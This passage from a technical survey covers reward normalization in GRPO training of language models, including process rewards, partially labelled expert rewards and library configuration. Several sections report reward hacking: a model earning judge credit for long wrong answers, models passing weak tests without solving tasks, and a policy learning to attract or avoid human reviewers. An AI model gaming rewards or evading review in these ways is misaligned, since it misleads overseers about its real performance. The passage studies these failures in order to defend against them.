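Another remedy is to cap the total. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) weights step scores so that an episode's process reward never exceeds 1. The standard deviation of that reward is then at most 0.5, however long the episode is.

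### One advantage over many tokens

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so how much each rollout or step influences the update also depends on how the program averages over tokens. The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens within each rollout, which gives all rollouts equal weight. Many programs now average over all the tokens in a group, so a rollout of 1,000 tokens counts ten times as much as one of 100. Xu and colleagues average over the tokens in each step and then over the steps, so a long explanation counts no more than a short command.

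A dense advantage that covers only some tokens has less influence in these averages. Suppose the final check's advantage applies to every token and the judge's advantage applies to a tenth of them. If the two are uncorrelated and have equal variance where they apply, the judge accounts for about 9% of the average squared advantage per token.

A single final reward can still credit early actions differently when several attempts share them. Suppose two of four household attempts begin with identical tokens that send the agent to the sink, and the other two begin with identical tokens that send it to the fridge. One sink attempt succeeds and the other three attempts fail. The success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, so the average advantage is +0.58 for the shared sink opening and −0.58 for the fridge opening.

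Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that outcome-only GRPO is equivalent to training with a process reward that assigns each opening shared by several rollouts the average outcome of those rollouts. The proof assumes one update per batch and averaging over all tokens. They also found that rollouts often shared openings in real training runs. When rollouts share no opening, each token is rewarded only for its rollout's final outcome.

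### What each step is compared with

The next choice is the unit of normalization, which determines the values that enter each mean and standard deviation.

| Unit | Comparison | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rollouts | a rollout's total against the totals of the others | loses which step earned the reward |
| Steps at the same position | step 10 against step 10 of the other rollouts | the rollouts may be in different situations |
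| Actions in the same state | an action against others taken in that state | states must recur |
| All steps pooled | a step against every step of every rollout | some steps score higher whatever the agent does |

Comparing steps at the same position works best when rollouts stay in similar situations. By step 10 of a household task, the agent may be washing the mug in one rollout and still looking for it in another. Fewer rollouts also reach late positions. If an episode ends when the agent succeeds, the remaining rollouts are mostly failures, so those in a group often all have the same outcome and the dense coefficient cancels.

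Xu and colleagues normalize returns across rollouts at the same position. When only one rollout reaches a position, they use its raw return as the advantage. Their rewards are never negative, so this advantage can't be either. If a failed attempt outlasts the others, its last steps can therefore be reinforced for any process reward they earn, but never discouraged.

In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a dialogue agent for dementia care against a simulated patient. They compare judge scores for the whole dialogue across the group. They also compare each turn's rewards, which measure how much the patient's distress and resistance fell, with those for the same turn in other dialogues. They then add the two advantages with equal coefficients. Because the turn advantage includes only the current turn's rewards, it does not grow with the length of the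 dialogue, but it also gives an action no credit for calming the patient in later turns.

Song and colleagues replace z-scores with ranks scaled to lie between −1 and 1. They argue that standardizing penalizes tied dialogues whenever one outlier moves the mean. If one of eight dialogues reduces distress at some turn and seven change nothing, the z-scores are +2.65 and −0.38, while the ranks give +1 and −0.14. Ranking still penalizes the tied dialogues in the same proportion to the improved dialogue's reward, but it limits how much weight a group with one rare difference can have.

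GiGPO compares whole rollouts, as usual, but also compares actions taken in the same state. For example, if two attempts both reach the kitchen with a dirty mug, comparing their next actions is a fair test of what to do there. Such matches are common in simulators with a limited number of states but rare in free-form text.

Pooling normalizes all steps together, as in the Dark Room study. If a judge always scores opening steps at 0.9 and closing steps at 0.3, every opening action appears good. In a fixed-length episode this pattern cancels on average, because it does not depend on the action, but it adds noise. It also inflates the standard deviation, which shrinks the normalized differences between actions at the same step.

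The process-supervision variant in the original GRPO paper also pools all the step rewards in the group to standardize them, then gives each token the sum of the standardized rewards from its own step onward. Summing after normalization brings back the horizon effect. With 50 steps left, the sum has a standard deviation between about 7 and 50, compared with 1 for a normalized final reward. To control the balance between step rewards and the final reward, a developer has to normalize after summing over time or use only the current step's reward.

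### PAPO: comparing correct answers with correct answers

*PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes which rollouts are compared. It trains models on mathematics with an outcome reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer and a process reward from a language-model judge. The judge follows a rubric and grades the reasoning 0 if fatally flawed, 0.5 if it has minor problems, and 1 if fully correct. Each solution gets a single grade, so the process reward does not grow with the number of steps.

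PAPO normalizes the outcome reward over the whole group and the grade only over the set C of correct answers:

A_out,i = (r_out,i − mean(r_out)) / std(r_out)

A_proc,i = (r_proc,i − mean_C(r_proc)) / std_C(r_proc) if answer i is correct, and 0 otherwise

The advantage is A_out,i + A_proc,i. If fewer than two answers are correct, the process term is zero throughout the group.

PAPO's restriction prevents wrong answers from earning any process advantage. It is meant to block a form of reward hacking that Tan and colleagues observed when they trained a 7B model on the judge's grades alone. Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0% over the first 300 steps. Responses then grew much longer while accuracy stagnated. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps as the grades approached their maximum. They attribute this to the judge giving some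 long, wrong answers a nonzero grade, which group normalization turned into a positive advantage.

The next table compares ways of combining the two rewards for the same model.

| Method | OlympiadBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 46.3% |
| Outcome multiplied by grade, then normalized | 46.7% |
| Separate normalization, grades compared over the whole group | 49.6% |
| PAPO | 51.3% |

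The product is a conditional reward, since only correct answers can earn it. Tan and colleagues attribute its weak result partly to groups in which every answer is correct and has a similar grade, where they say the advantages stay close to zero. But in those groups the product equals the grade, so dividing by its standard deviation gives the same advantages as PAPO, and the two methods differ only in groups with both correct and incorrect answers.

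Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and the judge grades three of them 1 and the fourth 0.5. The product gives the flawless answers advantages of +1.21, the flawed one +0.13 and the wrong ones −0.94. PAPO gives them +1.58, −0.73 and −1. PAPO therefore makes the correct answer with minor flaws less likely, while the product makes it slightly more likely.

With groups of eight, which Tan and colleagues used, every correct answer still ranks above every wrong one. With nine or more, a flawed correct answer can rank below a wrong one. If ten of sixteen answers are correct and only one of those ten is flawed, the flawed answer gets −2.2, while a wrong answer gets −1.3.

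The process term's share of squared advantage rises with the number of correct answers, although Tan and colleagues write that the two terms contribute on an equal footing. In a mixed group with c correct answers out of G, the share is c / (G + c), provided the grades vary. It is 33% when half the answers are correct and 47% when seven of eight are. In an all-correct group, it is 100%. The judge's influence therefore grows as the model improves. Halving the process term's coefficient lowered accuracy by about 3 points, so the extra influence seems to have helped in these runs.

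PAPO beat its baseline in 28 of 30 comparisons (five models on six benchmarks, with three random seeds each). Both losses were on the smallest Qwen model. For the 7B model, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% under ordinary GRPO but stayed near 44% under PAPO. GRPO's accuracy also fell to 43.0% late in training, while PAPO's kept improving.

The information in the judge's grades seems to matter, because giving correct answers random grades did worse than ordinary GRPO. Rewarding length among the correct answers briefly reached 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. On correct answers, the judge agreed with the majority of three human graders 94.6% of the time.

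Even this error rate can cause harm when the answers in a group differ little in quality. If a judge independently misgrades 5.4% of flawless answers, 36% of groups of eight flawless answers will contain at least one misgraded answer. If only one answer in the group is marked down, it gets an advantage of −2.65. Tan and colleagues raised accuracy to 54.7% by using a larger judge with a five-level rubric, but they changed the judge's size and the rubric at the same time.

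### Combining before or after normalization

Zhong, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Euphonium*, also normalize the two rewards separately, in training a model that generates videos by removing noise in a series of steps. One reward model scores the unfinished video at each step, and another scores the finished video. For video i at step k, the advantage is

A_{k,i} = (r_p,k,i − μ_p,k) / σ_p,k + (r_o,i − μ_o) / σ_o

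The method compares each video's process score with the scores of other videos at the same step, and its outcome score with those of the other finished videos. Comparing scores step by step suits this task because all videos have the same number of steps and share the same noise level at any given step. The advantage uses only the current step's process score, so the process and outcome terms each have a standard deviation of 1 regardless of the number of steps.

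On VBench2, a test of video quality, the full method scored 54.24, compared with 51.09 before training. Removing the process advantage lowered the score to 53.95, and removing the outcome advantage lowered it to 53.59. The process reward also affects the policy through its gradient, which steers the videos generated during training toward higher process rewards. Removing this steering lowered the score to 53.61, an effect that a measure based only on advantages would not include.

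Xu and colleagues instead combine the rewards before normalizing. Their process reward comes from programs that check intermediate results, such as whether a quotation appears in its source or an equation holds. With an outcome reward E and a step's process reward p_t, the reward at that step is

r_t = (1 − w) p_t, plus w E on the last step

Let S be the process reward still to come. When every rollout has the same outcome, the advantage becomes

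A = (S − S̄) / (std(S) + ε/(1 − w))

When every answer in a group is right, the weight w appears only beside the tiny constant ε, so values of 0.5 and 0.99 give almost identical advantages. Xu and colleagues present this as a benefit, because process rewards can still refine the model. The same formula applies when every answer is wrong. After 50 updates with the outcome reward alone, they draw w at random between 0 and 1 for each prompt, but this has almost no effect in these uniform groups.

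The process reward nevertheless raised a 4B model's accuracy from 57.7% to 60.2% on HotpotQA, which asks questions that require several documents. Replacing the programs with a language-model judge gave 58.3%. With PPO, the programs' reward raised accuracy from 55.1% to 57.6%. The settings list only one random seed.

The prediction reward in the Dark Room study had the same algebraic form but destroyed performance. This could be because the HotpotQA episodes lasted at most four steps instead of 50, or because the HotpotQA programs checked evidence from outside the policy, while the Dark Room agent could make its own predictions easier to satisfy. In a separate run, Xu and colleagues trained only on a process reward for finding the annotated evidence. Accuracy was 47.3%, barely above the untrained model's 46.8%, so the process reward was a poor substitute for the outcome reward but did not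 lower accuracy.

Neither paper's main experiments compare the two orders of normalization on the same task. The algebra favours separate normalization for a developer who needs w to work in uniform groups, but the papers' results do not show how much it would improve accuracy.

### Dense rewards at equal compute

All these comparisons leave out the compute needed to produce the dense reward. Singh and colleagues measured it for rewards obtained by sampling continuations from partial solutions. They gave each method the same budget of generated tokens, with continuations counted toward it, and also compared methods at equal training time. The project included 1,668 runs on six small models, but the equal-compute tests of dense rewards used only Qwen models. A written plan fixed each study's main comparisons in advance.

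After equal numbers of updates on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the dense reward with four continuations per cut gave accuracy 1.5 percentage points higher than outcome-only GRPO. But a budget of 12.25 million tokens was enough for 584 updates of outcome-only GRPO and only 50 with the dense reward. The table shows the difference in accuracy from outcome-only GRPO, in percentage points.

| Dense reward | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
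|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in predicted value | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, subtracted as a baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The critic predicts the chance of success from the policy's internal activations, so it needs no continuations. It had a small lead when compared at an equal number of tokens, but that lead disappeared when training time was included.

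The equal-time figures in the table were exploratory, and for the sampled rewards they compare short runs. A planned study therefore gave four variants as much time as outcome-only GRPO needed to use its full token budget, and allowed longer solutions. None did better than outcome-only GRPO. The two closest trailed it by 1.1 points, though the gap was not statistically significant for the variant with a single continuation per cut.

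Singh and colleagues also tested whether a dense reward adds a useful component to the update that reweighting whole rollouts cannot produce. They measured the cosine between this component and an estimate of the direction that raises accuracy, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.84 for the reward that used sampled continuations and −0.01 for a control reward in the style of PRIME. The control used the policy's own probabilities instead of a separately trained reward model, so it was not a test of PRIME.

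The equal-compute results cover mathematics problems with numeric answers, models of up to 4 billion parameters, and short training runs. In the main setting, solutions could have at most 380 tokens, and 73% of the initial samples were cut off, so the models partly learned to finish in time. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens shrank to 6.6 points. The variants were adaptations of published methods, not exact reproductions.

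Rewards that take less compute could perform better. A judge can grade a solution once, and a program can check an equation with almost no compute. But Tan and colleagues compared methods over the same number of epochs, and Xu and colleagues over the same number of updates, so neither comparison shows whether the gains would remain if outcome-only training used the judge's or verifier's compute for more updates.

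## True rewards given for only some episodes

Suppose the household agent's developer replaces the program that does the final check with a human expert, who can't check every attempt. The expert watches a random fraction q of the attempts and gives each of those a reward r_i. The judge still gives every attempt a score f_i, which serves as a proxy for the expert's reward. Let M_i be 1 if the expert watched attempt i and 0 otherwise.

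The expert's rewards for the other attempts are unknown, not zero. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) marks missing rewards with a separate symbol, ⊥, in its work on *monitored Markov decision processes*, a formal model of tasks in which an agent sees only some of its rewards. But a training program needs a number for every attempt, and the number used for the missing rewards affects the effective weight of the expert's reward stream.

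### Filling the gaps with zero

Zero filling replaces r_i with M_i r_i. If the true reward has mean μ and variance σ², the filled reward has variance

q σ² + q(1 − q) μ²

The second term reflects only which attempts the expert happened to watch. For a binary reward with a mean of 0.8 and q = 0.1, the two terms are 0.016 and 0.058, so about 78% of the variance comes from which attempts were watched. If all eight attempts in a group succeed and the expert watches one, GRPO gives the watched attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven −0.38, even though they were equally good.

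With random labelling, this luck averages out. The expected value of M_i r_i is q r_i, so in the plain policy gradient, the zero-filled stream's expected gradient points in the same direction as with full labelling but is q times as large. When q = 0.1, a coefficient of 1 on the expert's reward in a blend therefore acts like a coefficient of 0.1. Separate normalization restores the stream's variance, but in large groups its expected gradient is still only 15% of what it would be if the expert labelled everything, so its share of the variance greatly overstates its influence.

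The amount of luck depends on where zero is on the reward scale. If the expert gives 0 for success and −1 for failure, luck falls to 18% of the variance. Replacing missing rewards with the prompt's average reward removes the luck term, but the developer has to estimate that average.

Giving unlabeled attempts a reward of zero is more dangerous when experts choose which attempts to review. If they label an attempt y with probability q(y), its expected reward is q(y) r(y). The policy can then increase its expected reward by producing attempts that experts are more likely to review if rewards are positive, or less likely to review if rewards are negative.

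*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) nevertheless found zero filling "surprisingly effective" in several tasks where agents learned from a fixed dataset, and reduced the bias it causes by reweighting the data. The case against zero filling for a blend of rewards in an online policy update is based on the derivation above.

### Leaving unlabelled rollouts out

A program can instead compare labelled attempts only with one another and give the others no advantage from the expert's stream. This requires at least two labels in a group, and with groups of eight and q = 1/8, only 26% of groups have them. If the reward is binary, the labelled attempts must also include both a success and a failure. That happens in 15% of all groups at a success rate of 50%, and in 3% at a success rate of 5%.

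The expert could instead label every attempt in one group out of eight. The number of labels stays the same, but the average number of labelled pairs per group rises eightfold, from 0.44 to 3.5. The next table assumes a success rate of 50%, separate normalization with equal coefficients, and an uncorrelated judge whose scores vary in every group.

| Labelling, one label per eight attempts | Groups with a usable contrast | Expert's share of squared advantage |
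|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 15% | 4% |
| Whole groups | 12% | 11% |

Labeling whole groups uses the labels more efficiently, although it covers fewer prompts. In both cases the expert's share is far below half, because the expert's reward stream contributes nothing in most groups.

### Weighting labels by their probability

The loss of force under zero filling has a simple remedy, which is to divide each observed reward by the probability of observing it:

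r̂_i = (M_i / q) r_i

With this inverse-probability weighting, an attempt's expected estimate is q × r_i / q = r_i. When q is the same for every attempt, the estimate is the zero-filled reward multiplied by 1/q, so it contains the same proportion of labelling luck, and group normalization cancels the multiplier. The method is more useful when the probability varies, because dividing by q(y) removes the incentive to attract or avoid reviewers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives two conditions for a gradient estimate of this kind. Every response that could matter must have a positive probability of being audited, and the audits must have no systematic errors.

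The proxy can remove much of the noise. The corrected proxy starts from the judge's score and uses the expert's label only to repair the judge's error:

r̂_i = f_i + (M_i / q)(r_i − f_i)

Averaged over which attempts get labelled, the corrected proxy for attempt i equals f_i + (r_i − f_i) = r_i, however bad the proxy is. Multiplying it by ∇ log π therefore gives the same expected gradient as using the true reward.

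To find its variance, hold an attempt fixed. Only M_i/q is then random, with a variance of (1 − q)/q. Adding the variation between attempts gives

Var(r̂) = σ² + ((1 − q)/q) E[(r − f)²]

The added noise is proportional to the proxy's mean squared error. The table continues the example with a mean of 0.8 and q = 0.1.

| Proxy | Mean squared error | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None (f = 0, inverse-probability weighting) | 0.80 | 7.36 |
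| Always 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.60 |
| Binary judge, wrong 10% of the time | 0.10 | 1.06 |
| Binary judge, wrong 1% of the time | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Expert labels everything | n/a | 0.16 |

A binary judge that is wrong more than 16% of the time adds more noise than always guessing 0.8. A developer can limit this noise by multiplying f by a coefficient in both places where it occurs. This is a case of a general statistical method called *control variates*. *Simulation-aided Reinforcement Learning with Control Variates* (2026) gives the best coefficient as the covariance of f and the true reward divided by the variance of f. If the mean of f is known and its correlation with the true reward is ρ, this coefficient leaves 1 − ρ² of the original variance. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) applies the method to language model evaluation, where a judge with a correlation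 of 0.7 with human preferences reduces the human labels needed by 49% at the same variance.

With the corrected proxy, the developer also doesn't have to decide how much weight to give the judge. The proxy is the sum of (M_i/q) r_i and (1 − M_i/q) f_i, and the second term averages to zero for every attempt. The judge's score therefore doesn't affect the expected gradient, though it can contribute much of the variance. If the developer adds the score again as a separate dense reward, it will affect the expected gradient.

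The guarantee may not hold if the judge was trained on the expert's latest labels, because the judge will fit those attempts unusually well and the correction will underestimate the judge's errors on other attempts. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the same formula to measure success rates, avoids this by scoring each episode with a model fitted without that episode's part of the data.

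### Normalizing after the correction

Dividing all corrected rewards by a fixed number changes only the step size. But the standard deviation varies between groups, because it depends on whether the expert labelled the group and is largest when the correction is largest.

Suppose the judge gives attempt A a score of 1 and attempt B a score of 0, but the expert would give 0 to A and 1 to B. The expert labels both attempts with probability 0.1. Without labels, the rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B. With labels, they are 1 + 10 × (0 − 1) = −9 for A and 0 + 10 × (1 − 0) = 10 for B.

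| Advantage of A | No labels (90%) | Labels (10%) | Average | With the expert's rewards alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-only | +0.5 | −9.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Divided by the group's standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.8 | −1 |

The correction is large to make up for the 90% of cases in which nobody corrects the judge. Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the correction to the same size as the judge's error, so on average the policy learns to prefer the worse attempt.

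Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, prove the corresponding result for mean-only normalization. Their proxy is an easy-to-run test that a model can pass without solving the task. They call such a pass a hack. A stronger test, the audit, provides the true label for some of the passing responses. The expected gradient depends only on each response's probability of being audited and the size of the correction. Auditing whole groups instead of scattering the same number of audits across groups therefore changes the gradient's noise but not its average. The result covers only the gradient, and Adam and gradient clipping can still bias the parameter step.

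With GRPO's division, a single corrected response can dominate its group. In a worked example from the same paper, a group has four hacks and four ordinary failures, and an audit catches one hack. That hack gets an advantage of −2.42, while the three uncaught hacks get +0.59 each. As the audit probability falls, the expected update approaches what it would be without audits, because the penalty for a caught hack can't grow enough to offset how rarely hacks are caught.

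There is a way to keep the division. The program normalizes the proxy's scores and the true rewards separately, and only then applies the correction:

Â_i = A_i(f) + (M/q)(A_i(r) − A_i(f))

Here M is the same for the whole group, because computing A_i(r) requires labeling every attempt whose true reward is unknown. In the example, A gets +1 without labels and 1 + 10 × (−1 − 1) = −19 with them, so its expected value is the correct −1. Normalizing again would undo this. Li and colleagues credit the method to Sakib and colleagues.

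A standard deviation computed over a large batch is less harmful because it changes little from batch to batch. When computed over a small batch, it depends heavily on whether the batch contains any labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) recommends a fixed or slowly moving scale for corrected rewards.

### Unbiased but noisy

Li and colleagues also tested these estimates in training. They used Countdown-Code, an arithmetic task in which the model writes both a solution and a test, and started from a 3B model that hacked in about a quarter of its responses. They trained it for 40 steps and audited 28% of the passing responses. They penalized a caught hack more than an ordinary failure. Their per-response method, which they call inverse-probability weighting, has the form of the corrected proxy, because an unaudited response keeps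 its proxy reward.

In all three runs with mean-only normalization, this method reduced hacks to below 1% of responses late in training. In the one run that divided by the group's standard deviation, 19% of responses were still hacks. The group-level correction also worked, reducing hacks to between 0.35% and 2.19%.

Li and colleagues found both unbiased methods less accurate than a deliberately biased rule. The rule audits whole groups in order, starting with those that have the fewest passing responses, and does not enlarge the penalty to make up for missing audits. On held-out problems, the per-response correction scored 6.1 to 11.8 points lower than the rule, and the group-level correction scored 8.0 to 11.5 points lower. Auditing every passing response scored within about two points of the rule. Since the group-level correction has the same expected update as full auditing, its lower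 accuracy must come from noise. Choosing the audit probabilities to reduce that noise recovered 6.8 points in one run.

Recovering the true reward's gradient may also be too weak a goal. When a caught hack counted only as an ordinary failure, the per-response correction left a hack rate of 14.7% in a single run. The experiments also used stronger tests that are practical to run on everything, so they provide little evidence about experts who make mistakes.

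Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, let the developer trade noise for bias explicitly. Their update has the expected value

a × (true gradient) + (1 − a) × (proxy gradient)

so a is a weight on expected gradients, which no difference in reward variance can distort. At a = 1 the update is unbiased, but its variance cannot fall below S/n, where n is the number of labelled prompts and S is the part of the true gradient's variance that the proxy's gradient does not predict. More proxy scores do not lower this floor. If B is the distance between the two expected gradients and proxy scores are plentiful, the smallest total error comes at

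a = B² / (B² + S/n)

For example, if S/n is three times B², the best a is 0.25. More labels or a worse proxy move a toward 1.

For GRPO, Frankel and colleagues label whole groups, normalize each source of reward separately and estimate *a* from every labelled batch. On school mathematics with a 3B model, accuracy was 72.1% with 5% of prompts labelled and 75.2% with 30%. An unbiased method scored 1.5 to 2 points lower. They average over seeds but don't give the number in the main text. In a related experiment on training reward models, their method gained 5 points over using labels alone even when the proxy agreed with humans only half the time. A proxy at chance level contains no information about preferences, so some of that gain probably comes from regularization.

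Other training methods combine accurate data with data that is easier to collect in a similar way. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) estimates a gradient from a few episodes in an accurate environment and corrects it using many episodes from an environment that is easier to sample. Its follow-up, *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning* (2026), refits the correction's coefficient during training and switches the correction off when the data do not show that it reduces variance.

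### Labels for prompts instead of rollouts

Much of the work on GRPO with few labels deals with prompts that have no answer key. A program can check every rollout for a prompt against one answer key, so each key labels a whole group. *TraPO* (2025) uses true rewards where it has a key and otherwise rewards agreement among the model's own answers. It reports results close to full supervision with 10% of prompts labelled. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results than full supervision with the same fraction labelled.

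Neither result shows that the true reward dominated training. GRPO gives equal weight to every group whose rewards vary. If a tenth of prompts have labels, and groups with identical rewards are equally common among labeled and unlabeled prompts, true rewards account for only a tenth of the total squared advantage. The other nine tenths is only as reliable as the model's agreement with itself.

Missing labels can also change the balance among rewards. *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to verify claims with seven rewards, three of which need the true verdict. For unlabelled claims, it computes one of those three, coverage, using the most common verdict among the model's rollouts. If a program instead dropped all three and normalized the sum of the other four, those four would determine the whole advantage on unlabelled claims.

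A small set of labels can instead be used to estimate how often the proxy errs. If a binary proxy passes bad answers at rate ρ₀ and rejects good ones at rate ρ₁, the corrected reward is (f − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁), where f is the proxy's reward. When the rates are constant for a prompt, this only shifts and rescales its rewards, so normalization in ordinary GRPO cancels the correction. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics from corrections based on estimated error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes a method that estimates ρ₁ by sending about 10% of a rule's rejections to a small verifier. The method scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. But the same kind of correction failed when wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates.

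### When the agent decides what to observe

In active reinforcement learning, the agent takes a fixed penalty each time it chooses to see a reward. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) found that computing the value of seeing a reward is intractable even in the simplest problems, with a few actions and no changing state, so it compared rules of thumb. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes a task in which the agent should take the penalty everywhere because every reward affects the value of its first choice.

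Monitored decision processes extend this to agents that must act to make rewards visible. In an example from *Beyond Optimism*, the agent sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button. Every step also has a visible penalty that grows with the distance to the large coin. An agent that is optimistic about unseen rewards takes the small coin, because it is closer and ends the penalties sooner. This dense reward is informative and always visible, but the agent still has to press the button to learn which coin is better. When some rewards remain invisible whatever the agent does, the agent in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) aims for the best result under the worst values those rewards could have.

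## Measuring and setting the effective weights of a training run

Before adjusting a coefficient, a developer needs to know what the training library does with it. TRL, verl and NeMo RL are three open-source libraries that train language models with GRPO. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation as of June 2026 (after version 1.6.0), TRL adds the weighted rewards, with coefficients of 1 by default, and by default divides by each group's standard deviation. In verl's July 2026 source code, GRPO takes a single score per rollout, so the developer's own reward function has to combine the streams. verl also divides by the group's standard deviation by default. NVIDIA's *nemo rl configuration*, a tutorial configuration for a 9-billion-parameter model, turns reward normalization on as well.

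All three libraries added GDPO in 2026, but a developer has to select it. NVIDIA included it in version 0.6 of NeMo RL.

| Library | Separate normalization | Mean-only normalization |
|---|---|---|
| TRL | `multi_objective_aggregation="normalize_then_sum"` | `scale_rewards="none"` |
| verl | advantage estimator `gdpo`, with the rewards listed in `gdpo_reward_keys` | `norm_adv_by_std_in_grpo=False` |
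| NeMo RL | `adv_estimator` with the name `gdpo` | `normalize_rewards: false` |

Some of these settings interact. TRL defaults to eight rollouts per prompt and eight per device, so on one GPU each batch is a single group. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation (`scale_rewards="batch"`) is then the same as dividing by the group's. In this case, the last step of separate normalization also cancels the dense coefficient whenever all eight rollouts fail.

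In verl, the mean-only switch also affects `gdpo`. With the switch off, verl only centres each reward stream before adding them, and the final whitening makes the result equivalent to summing the rewards and dividing by one standard deviation for the batch. The whitening also runs over tokens rather than rollouts, so if good responses are shorter than bad ones, the average advantage per token is negative. Subtracting that average gives a positive advantage to every response in a group where all rewards are equal.

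The TRL-based code that Liu and colleagues published counts a missing reward as zero under both GRPO and GDPO. If experts label only some attempts, the developer has to handle the missing rewards before they reach this code.

Published recipes normalize rewards differently. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* includes a configuration for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model, that uses an accuracy reward and a format reward with 16 rollouts per prompt. By default, TRL adds the two rewards and normalizes the sum. Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2, a later model, skips the division by the standard deviation. That change was meant to correct the weighting of easy and hard questions, not the balance between rewards. In their own mathematics runs, Liu and colleagues normalized each reward separately, with 16 rollouts per prompt and a batch size of 512.

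### What the coefficient controls

The ratio w_s/w_d means something different under each scheme.

| Scheme | What the ratio sets | Failure to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, then divide by the group's standard deviation | exchange rate between the raw rewards, but only in mixed groups | the dense reward controls every uniform group at any nonzero coefficient |
| Mean-only | exchange rate between the raw rewards in every group | a reward with a small range has almost no influence |
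| Separate normalization | ratio of the streams' standard deviations in groups where both vary | tiny differences in a nearly constant stream become full-sized |
| One scale per stream, tracked over time | exchange rate between long-run standard deviations | the first success after a long run of failures gets an enormous advantage |

### What to log

The most useful number to log is each stream's share of squared advantage. Let A_{k,i} be the part of rollout i's advantage that comes from stream k. It equals w_k (r_{k,i} − r̄_k) divided by whatever the scheme divides by, which is σ_R for GRPO, 1 for mean-only normalization and σ_k for separate normalization. Any batch-level divisor applies as well. The parts add up to the full advantage A_i, and the stream's share over a batch is

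Σ_i A_{k,i} A_i / Σ_i A_i²

A developer should compute this share once over all groups and once over only the groups that contain both successes and failures. If the sparse stream's share is 85% in the mixed groups but only 50% overall, the groups that all succeeded or all failed are lowering it, and raising the sparse stream's coefficient will barely help.

The share should also be averaged in the same way as the loss. When the loss averages over tokens, as TRL's does by default, each rollout should be weighted by its number of tokens.

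It also helps to log each stream's standard deviation within groups, the correlations between streams, and the fraction of groups in which each stream is uniform, to see why a share is high or low. The standard logs don't always include these numbers.

Swift, another training library, computes each reward's standard deviation over all completions, according to its documentation. The standard deviation therefore includes differences between prompts, which GRPO removes. Suppose the policy succeeds 10% of the time on half the prompts and 90% on the rest. The standard deviation is 0.5 over all completions but 0.3 for any one prompt.

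Averaging the groups' standard deviations is also misleading, because the variance shares depend on the square root of the average variance. At a success rate of 10% and with groups of eight, the average standard deviation is 0.21, while the square root of the average variance is 0.28. For the correlations, a developer can subtract each group's mean from each stream and then pool all the rollouts, which avoids an undefined correlation in groups where every rollout gets the same reward.

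TRL and Swift also log the fraction of rollouts in groups whose rewards have zero standard deviation. In the GRPO code that Liu and colleagues reproduce, this check uses the weighted sum of the rewards. Like a filter on total rewards, it misses groups that are uniform only in the sparse reward, so the developer has to check that reward separately.

### One gradient per stream

Variance shares can't distinguish a useful signal from noise, so measuring gradients occasionally, perhaps every 50 updates, is worthwhile. The program takes one batch of rollouts and computes the advantages as usual. It then runs the backward pass with A_{s,i} in place of A_i, saves the gradient g_s, and clears the gradient buffers without taking an optimizer step. It does the same for the dense stream. The two gradients add up to the total gradient g. Penalties such as the one for drifting from the original model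 need a separate pass.

For each stream, the developer records the norm ‖g_k‖ and the cosine of the angle between g_k and g. The stream's gradient share is the cosine multiplied by ‖g_k‖/‖g‖. One or two extra backward passes every 50 updates take far less time than computing separate gradients at every update, as GCR-PPO does. If storing a full gradient for each stream takes too much memory, as it can with a large model, the developer can measure only a few layers, although the shares may differ between layers.

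Each stream has to keep the divisor from the complete calculation. Under GRPO, running the program with the other stream's coefficient set to zero gives the wrong answer, because the program then divides the remaining stream by its own standard deviation, which rescales it to a standard deviation of one.

A developer can split the prompts into two halves and take the inner product of g_k from one half with g from the other, so that the gradient a random judge produces by chance doesn't count as influence. The sampling noise in the two halves is independent, so this product averages to zero for a random judge.

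Clipping can prevent the separate gradients from adding up to the total, because whether it removes a token's gradient depends on the sign of the advantage. One stream's advantage can have a different sign from the summed advantage.

Suppose a token's ratio is 1.3, the upper limit is 1.2, and the advantage is +1 from the sparse stream and −0.4 from the dense one. The total advantage is +0.6, so clipping removes the token's gradient from the actual update. When each stream has its own pass, clipping removes only the sparse part, because a negative advantage pushes the ratio down. The dense pass still contributes 1.3 × (−0.4) = −0.52 times the gradient of the token's log-probability.

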